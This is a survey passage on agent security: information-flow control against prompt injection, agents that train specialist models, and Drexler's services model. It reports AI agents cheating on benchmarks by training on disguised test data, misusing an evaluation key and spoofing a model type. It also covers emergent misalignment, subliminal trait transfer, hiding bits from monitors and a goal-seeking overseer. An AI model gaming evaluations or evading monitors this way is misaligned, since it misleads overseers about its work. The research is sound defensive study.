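*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes Fides, which lets the planning model look at untrusted data but then restricts what it may do. Every piece of data has two labels. One lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. The other marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that mixes the two is untrusted.

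When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model then has three choices:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable. Fides can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may allow the planning model to act on a yes or no, since one bit is too little to carry an injected command.
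- It can read the variable itself, in which case its whole context becomes untrusted.

An agent may then take a consequential action only if it decided on that action in a trusted context, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. A developer can require either rule or both, depending on the tool. The lawyer's agent can have a quarantined model summarize the contract and then email the result, because it decided to send the email without having read the clause. An agent told to do whatever Alice's email requests has to read the email to decide what to do, so it would need a person's approval to act.

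On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks. Fides without its two rules allowed 21, because the model sometimes read a variable that contained an attack. With the rules on, none succeeded. Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked several times as many recorded attacks as Fides, but they tested a simplified stand-in for Fides that had one label per value. Fides itself uses sets of readers, which work much like ChainCaps' sets of sinks, so the comparison is weak evidence about Fides itself.

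*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, which measure how often such an agent has to ask for help. Many products already ask the user to approve every consequential action. Information-flow control can skip the request when its rules show that the action is safe. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that always asked completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing an approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planning model knows the rules and tries to account for them in its plans. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

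Prudentia avoids some of these approvals by asking the user to vouch for a document instead of for each action based on it. If an email lists ten chores, the user approves the email once, but that one decision matters far more. A lawyer who vouched for the contract without noticing the clause would turn the clause into a trusted instruction.

Fides doesn't stop information from leaking through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent emails the finance department only when someone's salary exceeds $200,000. The email may contain no salary data, but anyone who knows the rule can infer from its arrival that the salary is above $200,000. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because blocking it would rule out almost any visible action after an agent has read something secret.

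*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) is stricter. Its planning model writes one complete plan, and a checker traces both the data and the conditions through it before any tool runs. The system also keeps the labels on anything it stores, so a false account number in Monday's invoice is still untrusted when the user asks on Tuesday to pay it. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the flow checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks, such as paying an invoice, require an agent to act on outside information.

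### Leaks through a permitted public destination

All these systems decide based on labels, histories and destinations, not on what a message says. They therefore share the weakness that Tran-Truong and colleagues proved for DelegateGuard in the code review tests, where an agent that knew of a secret software flaw could reveal it in a permitted public comment.

The proof assumes that the secret can carry the same labels as the harmless text, which is true if the agent can lie about the labels or if the task requires permission to post data with those labels. Reliable labels can avoid the problem, but if ChainCaps used them to bar the secret flaw from the public repository, it would also bar every comment the agent writes after reading about the flaw. CaMeL and Fides do better if the comment can be written without the secret, because the secret can stay in a variable that the comment never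 uses. If a reviewer needs to know about the flaw to write a useful comment, a person or another system has to read the comment before it is posted.

A filter can automatically keep a limit attached to data as it passes through a chain of tools, but the one Tran-Truong and colleagues tried blocked four of five legitimate actions. In complete workflows, the agents finished only 20% of their ordinary tasks with the filter on.

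The filter did so badly because it checked every message, wherever it was going. The only legitimate action it allowed was the public code comment. If it had checked only public code comments and left the other destinations to DelegateGuard, the two together would apparently have stopped all the leaks in this test without blocking any legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of check but have not yet tested the combination.

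Even a filter that recognized rephrased secrets could miss a small one, because an agent can hide it in text that looks normal. If the agent can choose among 1,024 ordinary comments, its choice conveys ten bits, enough to reveal a salary to the nearest thousand dollars.

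## What changes when the agent trains its own specialists?

Somebody else made the formatter in the lawyer's case, but an agent with a powerful graphics processor (GPU) can make one itself. It downloads a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions reliably, and trains it further on examples of the job, such as old briefs in the firm's house style. Developers call this stage post-training, and its most common form is fine-tuning. This training changes the model's weights and produces a specialist that nobody has reviewed.

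### What a new model starts with

Miller's rules of parenthood and endowment apply to a newly trained model. At first, only its maker can reach it, and its only authority is what the maker passes on. New weights are a file, which can't open a contract or send mail until someone connects it to tools. If the orchestrator connects its new formatter to one input and one output, the formatter can use nothing else. An orchestrator therefore can't escape its own limits by training a helper, as long as the computers that run the training follow the same rules.

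Training adds ability, and no field of a grant measures it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents train small base models for several tasks, including function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly written tool call. On average, the models got 1.5% of these calls right before training and 75.9% right after Claude Opus 4.6 trained them. Suppose an administrator had granted one of these models a mail tool before training, when it could hardly write a valid call. After training, the model could use the tool, though the grant had not changed.

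Training can also pass on information. If the orchestrator trains a formatter on the firm's contracts, the formatter may be able to repeat parts of them even if it holds no capability to open any. Miller's rules track what a program can reach, but not the information it starts with. The training data is in effect a further endowment that is not recorded in any grant.

### Training resources as separate grants

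An agent needs at least five things to train a model, and a developer could grant each of them separately. The limits below are inferences from how grants work for other tools.

| Resource | Possible limits | What revocation leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | GPU-hours, end date | Models already saved |
| Data | Named datasets, for training only | What the model learned from them |
| Starting weights | One base model and its descendants | Copies and descendants |
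| Other models' outputs | Named models, number of requests | Text already collected |
| Evaluation access | Number of tests, scores with or without the answers | Scores already seen |

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that comes close to this arrangement. Its agents work in sandboxes and reach the GPUs through a single command, which has separate functions for running jobs, requesting evaluations, bringing in data and saving models. A service removes test questions from every dataset an agent brings in. The evaluator runs where the agents can't change it, and a second, held-out test is kept secret from them. The agents may not call or download any outside model. The system records which earlier models each new one came from.

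Zhou and colleagues built these barriers mainly to keep their measurements honest, and they left every research decision to the agents. Earlier versions of Athanor required approval for each experiment, but Zhou and colleagues found that this held stronger agents back more than it helped. Separate interfaces for each resource don't seem to hold agents back in the same way. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents separate interfaces for data, training, evaluation and record-keeping, and GPT-5.4's average score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2 to 26.9. They designed the interfaces as guidance, so the result doesn't show how well such interfaces would restrain an agent that tried to get around them.

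A training job needs its own permissions, because it runs code the agent wrote and has to read both the data and the weights. If the job can also open network connections, it can send either of them anywhere. It should be able to read its inputs, write one new model to storage and do nothing else.

Limits on using other models' outputs are harder to enforce, since the orchestrator is itself a model and can write training examples. Rank and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5 make up medical questions and answers for a model it was training. Public datasets also contain much text from other models. The agents in Athanor couldn't call a stronger model, but at least three quarters of the public data in each agent's first training set came from a single collection of reasoning examples distilled from such a model.

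A cap on computing time is easy to enforce but limits ability only crudely. The agents in Athanor spent about $11,800 on GPUs and their own running costs to raise a model's score from 16 to 66. The first $1,100 raised the score to about 50, so a budget of less than a tenth of the total would have produced about two thirds of the improvement.

### How good agents have become at training models

In PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, an agent gets a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It gets no starter code or training data and has to submit a trained model. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling, writing and health advice. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which post-training by the base models' developers adds less.

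The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' official post-trained versions. Some of the agent's gain came only from better formatting. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and they scored 18.1% without any further training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

On the narrow task of function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, while Google's official version scored 67%. This doesn't mean the agent was the better engineer, because Google had trained its model for many uses and the agent had trained for one. The 89% may also be inflated, because the public dataset for this test labels the test questions as training data, and the same agent trained on them with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues replaced the score of any run they caught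 doing this with the untrained model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed their check, but the check can make mistakes.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The version of *PostTrainBench* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the original seven tests. Its own system, in which separate agents propose, build and criticize each experiment, reached 39.0% with the open model GLM-5.2. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses version 1.2 of the benchmark, which leaves out function calling, and gives results for a single base model, Qwen3-4B. Because the tests differ, the last column below shows how much of the gap between the untrained and official models each agent closed.

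| Test and agent | Untrained | Agent's model | Official model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| Original, GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 66% |
| Original, TrainExplorer | 7.5 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 72% |
| Version 1.2, GPT-6 Astra | 15.5 | 50.8 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Version 1.2, Claude Fable 5.1 | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |
| Athanor, four Claude Opus 5.5 agents | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 102% |

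The Athanor result is the most impressive, because the agents had to produce one model that was good at six different things. On a held-out test the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the official one 47.9. The difference is no larger than chance could explain, so the two models are about level. Four agents with eight GPUs each worked for 104 hours, which is far more than PostTrainBench allows. Their model also fell short of the reasoning models from the official model's developer, the best of which scored 80.5 on the main test.

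A model can be trained to get better at training other models. In RSI-Prime, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on records of 350 earlier training projects. Its score as a trainer on version 1.2 rose from 36.6 to 48.2, with the same ten hours and the same GPU both times. The records overlapped with the programming test, but scores also rose on the other five tests.

### Rules that agents broke

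Rank and colleagues told the agents in writing not to train on test questions, change the evaluation script or start from any model except the one provided. But the agents had open internet access and a general command shell, so little prevented them from ignoring those rules. Another AI model inspected each run's code afterwards.

As more agents were added, this audit flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning training on test material, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into its training data and added the suffix "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one of the base models and submitted the developer's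 official version instead.

The agents had a key for OpenAI's models because some of the tests use one of those models as the judge, and their instructions allowed them to use the key only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text still available to the model. The written rule made such violations much less common, but it is a weak control for a ten-hour task if the agent can lose access to it partway through.

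Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, since the best-scoring agent had the most flags. Their data support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

### Violations that a narrower grant would have stopped

Rank and colleagues didn't rerun the violations with tighter limits, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from how the agents broke each rule.

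| What an agent did | Narrower grant | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Used the evaluation key to generate data | The evaluation service holds the key | Yes |
| Submitted the official model | Storage accepts only descendants of the base model | Yes |
| Edited the evaluation code, in an early trial | The evaluator runs outside the sandbox | Yes |
| Downloaded test questions | Data comes only from a screened collection | Yes, if the screening recognizes them |
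| Used a public dataset containing problems derived from a test | The same | Perhaps, since reworded problems are hard to recognize |
| Wrote training examples to match the questions it had failed | The evaluator returns only scores | Mostly, but the agent loses useful feedback |
| Wrote test problems into its own code | The same | Only if the agent hadn't memorized them |

The key is a clear case of ambient authority, because anything the agent ran could use it for any purpose, although the task required only one. If a separate service had held the key and accepted only a model to evaluate, the agent wouldn't have needed to remember the rule.

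Limiting what an agent is granted cannot stop it from using test questions it has memorized. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags concerned HumanEval, a programming test that has been public since 2021, and the model may well have seen its problems during training. An agent with no internet access and no view of the test could still write them out from memory. A held-out test like Athanor's handles this better because it makes such cheating useless instead of trying to prevent it.

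Even an evaluator outside the sandbox can give a misleading result if it relies on information from the agent. In another run, Gemini 3 Pro had trained a model on a different text format from the one the evaluation script would use. The script set the format according to the model's declared type, so the agent changed the declared type to that of a different model family. It reported the trick in its final message. Like Hardy's compiler, the script used a supplied value without checking whether the supplier should be allowed to choose it. An evaluator could instead take the type from the record of the model's ancestry.

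### Why a specialist may not stay narrow

A model trained as a formatter can learn more than formatting, and some of what else it learns is harmless and even useful. The agents in Athanor trained their model on four kinds of simulated household task. It then completed about 75% of tasks of two other kinds, where the base model had scored zero. Evaluators have begun to measure such side effects. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, also scores the trained model on tasks that were not its target.

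Unwanted behavior can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as recommending that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

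The kind of bad data also affects how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them give harmful recommendations.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly among the largest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. An earlier claim that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model largely did not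 hold once they controlled for answer length.

It seems safe to conclude that narrow training can have broad bad effects, but not that it usually does. A developer can't yet predict which specialists will be affected, although there may be early signs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted a model's answers after narrow training from its internal activity before the training. They also tried different training schedules, but none left the model clearly better aligned when it learned the narrow task equally well.

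An agent that trains its own specialists adds to this risk because it chooses the data. Zhou and colleagues found that their agents often caught problems with the format, length or difficulty of training examples but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. An agent that collects programming examples from the web could therefore gather a lot of insecure code without noticing. An attacker could also publish such examples on purpose.

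Testing the finished specialist only on its own job would miss the problem, and broader tests may miss some of it too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites Dubiński and colleagues, who found that three countermeasures developers use all reduced misalignment, but that some of what remained appeared only after particular prompts, including harmless ones. A narrow grant helps because it doesn't depend on finding the fault. A misaligned formatter that can send its output to only one destination can still spoil a brief or mislead the orchestrator that reads it, but it can't contact anyone else.

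### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the training data more carefully may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

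The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, and a simplified calculation suggests why. Let θ₀ be the weights they share at the start and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. For a small change, the teacher's output on any input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

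ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change Δ is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, or at worst not at all. The calculation doesn't show that the movement is large enough to matter, and it doesn't apply to a student that starts from different weights.

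Researchers are still working out how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It is hard to tell whether this explains the GPT results, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its fine-tuning service worked. Researchers can't simply repeat those experiments either, since the service is no longer available for those models, according to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

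If LoRA is the cause, full fine-tuning would be safer, but agents often choose LoRA. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex used it for nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose full fine-tuning in about two thirds of cases.

Agents can also create the conditions for such transfer unintentionally. In the last stage of the Athanor project, the agents had a merged model answer practice problems, kept the shortest correct answers, and fine-tuned on them. The teacher and student came from the same base model, and the filter checked only correctness and length. Zhou and colleagues don't report that any unwanted trait spread this way, but nothing in the procedure would have caught one. A grant to train on other models' outputs could require a teacher that comes from a different model family or has passed the safety tests the student must pass.

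### Whether weights inherit restrictions on their training data

Suppose the law firm trains a drafting specialist on contracts from twelve clients, and each client lets the firm use its documents only for that client's own legal matters. The specialist's weights are stored data derived from those contracts, much like a very compressed summary. ChainCaps limits a summary to uses that every source allows, and a natural inference is that the weights should be limited in the same way. Under that rule, the firm can't use the specialist at all, because no legal matter meets all twelve clients' terms.

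The strict rule is a sensible default, even though it seems excessive for a model that has mostly learned how lawyers punctuate. Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, and nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced a particular answer. The results on hidden traits also suggest that a model can absorb things that a filter on the text doesn't detect. The firm should therefore need a good reason to relax the rule.

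The firm could avoid most of the conflict by using LoRA to train a separate set of additional weights for each client. The shared base model would stay unrestricted, each client's set would contain only that client's limit, and the system would load only the set for the current matter. But the specialist would then learn nothing from comparing clients, and that comparison may have been the reason for training it on all twelve.

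Alternatively, a person could approve wider use after testers fail to extract confidential text from the model, although other attempts might still succeed. Training with differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the weights. It usually makes the model less accurate, and it protects a secret that appears in many of a client's documents less than one that appears once.

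Restrictions would also have to carry over when models are merged. The final model in Athanor was an average of several others and included the results of training by all four agents. If one agent had used a restricted file, the restriction should apply to the final model too, even if the agent that submitted that model had never seen the file. Athanor's record of each model's ancestors would be enough to determine automatically which restrictions apply, if someone had labelled the data.

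### Why nobody can recall copied weights

A caretaker can stop only the requests that pass through it, so it can't stop someone who has copied a model's weights from running the model on another machine. A model with four billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 8 gigabytes, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in 64 seconds. A set of LoRA weights is often less than a hundredth of that size and could be sent in under a second, well before most revocation notices arrive.

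A developer who wants to be able to withdraw a specialist should therefore let other agents send it requests but not read its weights. This makes it harder for teams to build on each other's models. The agents in Athanor fetched models from one another 57 times, and after the first 21 hours every new best model combined the work of several agents. They could do much of this without having copies of the model files if a training job could load a model by reference and write its result only to protected storage.

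Someone who can only send requests to a specialist can still copy some of its ability by collecting enough of its answers and training a student model on them. The student will keep working after the owner shuts the specialist down. A cap on requests slows this down. If the student starts from the same base model as the specialist, it may also acquire traits that the answers don't visibly contain.

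Withdrawing data after training raises a similar problem. If one of the twelve clients revokes its permission, the firm can delete the contracts, but the weights will still reflect them. The surest remedy is to go back to the last model not yet trained on those contracts and repeat the later training without them. The firm can use a record of ancestry to identify which models to replace. Retraining may be affordable for a small specialist, since the entire Athanor project cost about $11,800, but it doesn't affect copies that other companies have already made.

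## Is a system of specialists safer than one general model?

The law firm could give the whole contract job to one general model, which would read, summarize, format and send, or divide it among several models that each take one step and hold only the authority for that step. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a divided design for AI as a whole. It argued that a large collection of bounded services could do any task people can, even at a superhuman level, and would be easier to control than a single agent that pursues its own goals and keeps improving itself. Most writing on AI safety at the time pictured AI with that range of abilities, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), as such an agent.

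### General ability as a set of services

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's main example is language translation. The system takes in a text, returns a translation, and stops. An excellent translator might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Its task, computing power and time are all limited.

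No single service can do everything, so the system needs a way to produce new services as clients request them. Other services do this work. One discusses the request with the client, others design, build and test the new system, and others monitor it after release. These services can also build better versions of one another, so AI progress could accelerate without any system rewriting itself. Some of the products may be agents, such as self-driving cars, as long as each has a stable design and a bounded job.

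Drexler gives several reasons to expect a system of specialists to be safer. One is that a bounded task gives a system little reason to seek power. Safety researchers worry that an agent with almost any long-term goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with most goals. But neither helps a system whose task is only to translate a sentence. Cost should also keep specialists narrow, because developers who pay for computing will leave out whatever the task doesn't need. Drexler expected, for example, that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

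Developers can also separate learning from use. They can test a fixed version of a service before releasing it, and later replace it with a version trained on many users' experience. A client can ask several services for answers and several others to criticize those answers, so a deceptive service would have to fool the critics or get them to cooperate.

Drexler acknowledges that dangers would remain. Advanced services would make it easier to build a self-improving agent, and he thinks someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. People with bad intentions could also use the services. Services that work closely together might start to behave like a single agent without anyone planning it, and he leaves the conditions for avoiding this to further study. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

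### How language models changed the argument

OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after the report came out. Since then, developers have mostly trained broad models and adapted them to many jobs, and the same model may now translate, plan a route and write code. Competition has made models cheaper to run, but it hasn't removed the skills that a particular job doesn't need, so the argument from cost has failed in its original form.

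In 2023, Drexler revisited his report and concluded that the services model still described quite well how AI is organized. He had expected specialized systems, but a general model can fill a narrow role after fine-tuning or with suitable instructions. He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened one of his arguments, that combining every ability in one system would be very complicated. He was concerned that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also imitate a dangerous agent.

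As Drexler pictured specialists in 2019, the lawyer's formatter would be safe largely because it could only format. A formatter made from a general model may also know how to attack a server or talk a stranger into helping. Only its instructions and permissions keep it to formatting, and a hidden clause can override the instructions. Much of the safety that Drexler expected from limited ability therefore has to come from restricting what specialists are permitted to do.

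### What a divided system offers, and on what conditions

Dividing a system lets developers give each part less authority. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that splits the work of a single model between two. The orchestrator, with 235 billion parameters, chooses actions such as tool calls but doesn't write to the user. A smaller model writes the reply from a structured specification and cannot choose a new action, look anything up or escalate the case. If a user's message tricks the smaller model, the direct damage is limited to a bad reply.

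The orchestrator still holds the authority to act, so an attacker has good reason to target it instead. The smaller model would also regain much of its lost ability to act if the orchestrator acted on the text it returned, for the same reason that Miller's second program could change a password file it had no permission to write. The division therefore helps only if information and instructions flow in one direction, or if a monitor checks what comes back.

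Developers can also read the messages between parts, whereas most of what happens inside a single model is numbers that nobody can interpret. Drexler imagines a system that organizes food production and normally calls on services for preparing and delivering food. If it called on a service for making nerve poisons, a monitor could raise an alarm without understanding the model's internal reasoning.

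Monitoring the messages works only if they don't carry more than the monitor can check. Parts that exchange ordinary prose can hide information in their choice of words. The two-model assistant avoids some of this risk because its tools return small structured objects where possible. Ordinary software can check the identifiers and reason codes in these objects before the second model writes anything. A field with 16 permitted codes can carry at most four bits of information. Such codes may be enough for a refund request, but not for a contract summary, which has to be written in sentences.

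A separate part is easier to test. Its makers can try it in many settings and, as Drexler points out, they don't have to wonder whether it is behaving well only to serve a larger goal of the surrounding system. But the part has to stay fixed after the test, and an agent that updates its own memory doesn't. The part also needs a limited range of inputs. Testers can cover most of what a date parser will receive, but only a tiny share of what someone could type to a language model. Tests of single parts also miss the dangerous combinations that Spera and others describe. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

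Finally, developers can replace a part that proves faulty or unsuitable. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a simple case in which separate classifiers check requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for possible misuse. When they detect it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replaces Fable 5 for that answer and the rest of the chat. Anthropic could add this protection without retraining Fable 5, although it says the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests.

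Replacing a faulty specialist requires a substitute that can do the same job and doesn't share the fault. Even a better substitute can be dangerous in the old system. Xie and colleagues found that a newer model made the same add-ons far more harmful. A firm that upgrades one specialist should therefore test the whole system again, which makes having separate parts less convenient.

### Whether one part ends up with the whole problem

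Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has put a dilemma to Drexler. If the parts are too weak, they lack what makes intelligence powerful, and the system cannot do the difficult things people want from it. If they are strong enough, one of them contains a general intelligence, and its developers face the full problem of making that part safe.

Drexler replied that he doesn't assume weak parts. His argument is that highly intelligent systems would find it hard to conspire under conditions that developers can easily create. In the 2019 report, Drexler lists conditions that make a conspiracy fragile:

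- It needs many participants.
- It fails if even one of them refuses.
- The participants have different histories and objectives.
- Each of them decides once and cannot see most of what the others do.
- They lack shared knowledge about their situation.

A developer could create these conditions by having several different models propose answers and other models criticize those answers, without letting any model remember earlier rounds.

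This reply accepts that a single part might be dangerous and relies on the other parts to catch it. That seems reasonable when the part only makes proposals and a critic can recognize a bad one. It doesn't help if the part can act directly, because an agent that can send an email doesn't need another agent's agreement. The critics have to be able to block a proposal before it is carried out, as a reference monitor would, and they have to be good enough to notice a subtle flaw. Some researchers would go further and have software check the strongest part's engineering designs against a mathematical specification. The developers then wouldn't have to trust the part as much, but they would have to trust that the specification describes the real world accurately.

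Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, treats the same dilemma as a matter of degree. Making each service more powerful makes it easier to build a system that can compete with a single agent, but harder to make each service safe. The services might be both safe and useful at some intermediate level of power, but this is not guaranteed.

Ngo also doubts that people can divide every task. To write the comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that came from many conversations and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how separate services would share that work. The contract raises a similar difficulty if clause 4 limits the client's liability and clause 31 removes the limit in certain cases. If one specialist reads the first half and another reads the second, neither will see both clauses, and an orchestrator that sees only their summaries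 may miss the connection. The firm can avoid this by giving one model the whole contract, but that model then needs more authority.

Different tasks also draw on many of the same skills, so Ngo expected it to be more efficient to combine those skills in one system. Language models have largely proved him right. He also argued that systems whose parts each have a role people must specify or understand will lose to systems that learn how to arrange their own parts. This is less clear, because developers still divide software into parts they understand to make it easier to debug and extend. The two-model assistant is a recent example.

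Ngo's most serious concern is the overseer, the part that combines all the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out plans over long periods, so the argument from short, bounded tasks would not cover it. If it had a goal of its own, it could use every service to pursue that goal. Ngo imagines a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company removes the executive, joins its narrow systems together and tells the combined system to maximize shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous.

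In an agent system, the orchestrator is the overseer. DelegateGuard and similar systems limit it by denying it any authority the user hasn't granted, however well it plans. They help much less when the user grants it authority as broad as running a company. Still, even Ngo thinks that a superintelligent system made of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent with unbounded goals. His main doubt is whether the safer design would survive competition.

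### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains why a system of specialists might not be safer. The essay opposes a stricter proposal than Drexler's, under which AI systems would only give information and people would carry out or approve every action. Gwern argues that agents would be more intelligent than such tools and would outcompete them commercially.

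The commercial argument rests on delay. Suppose a person's approval takes up a share h of the total time for a job, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

The speedup can't exceed 1/h, however large k gets. If approval takes half the time, the job can never run more than twice as fast. The delay also matters more as AI improves. A job with nine hours of machine work and one hour of approval spends 10% of its time waiting for a person. If the machine work becomes 90 times faster, it takes six minutes, and the wait is 91% of the total. Removing the person would then make the job eleven times faster, and in some fields it may also reduce errors. According to Gwern, by about 2007 chess players who worked with computers were losing more and more games through their own mistakes.

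Companies seem to be responding to this pressure, since many in the survey Zorz reported have dropped human approval for some actions. But the argument applies to human approval, not to limits in general. A monitor checks a grant in microseconds, so it adds almost nothing to h. A trading firm that can't have a person approve each trade can still cap the size of its trades in advance. Automatic limits on authority are therefore among the safeguards most likely to survive competition.

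Gwern argues that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own actions. It can decide which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also do anything a pure tool can by taking no other action, so given enough experience it should never do worse.

Most of these choices require data and computing time, but not access to the outside world. The agents in Athanor, for example, made all their research decisions inside sandboxes. Other choices, such as searching the internet or collecting new data, need outside access. A developer can limit this access, but the agent will then sometimes do worse than a rival with more freedom.

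A pure planning tool may also lead its users to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses all of its owner's best resources, and the AI itself may be one of them. Even without a hidden motive, a planner might therefore recommend that its owner give it more authority. Under the rules for grants, that recommendation would be a request for a wider grant, which a person would have to decide on.

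Training can push in the same direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It adds that AI companies want agents because their customers do. Drexler's model allows for agents, so this doesn't refute it, but it makes his hope that most services would have no open-ended goals seem less likely to be met.

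### Separating the plan from the power to act

Developers can divide a system by function instead of by task. Some later writers, influenced by Drexler, say an agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. Different parts of a system can supply these. For example, a navigation app plans the route, while the driver chooses the destination and steers. CaMeL similarly uses one model to plan and an interpreter to act.

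Developers may not be able to train a very good planner that has no goals of its own, and a company could deliberately build a bias into one. Even a planner with no tools has all of the interpreter's authority, in Miller's sense, if the interpreter carries out every plan it receives. Separating the two protects the user only if the interpreter or a person can reject a plan.

### When nobody designs the system

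Drexler's safety measures need a designer to set the boundaries between the system's parts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites his report as a precedent but considers what could happen without such a designer. In its "patchwork" scenario, general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, and a third write code to analyze them, while an orchestrator combines the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

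They expect this to make economic sense, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and a frontier model costs too much for most tasks. Standard protocols such as MCP help agents find and use each other. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces an orchestrator that makes better use of agents already in the network. Some parts of the system might be people whom the agents hire for narrow jobs.

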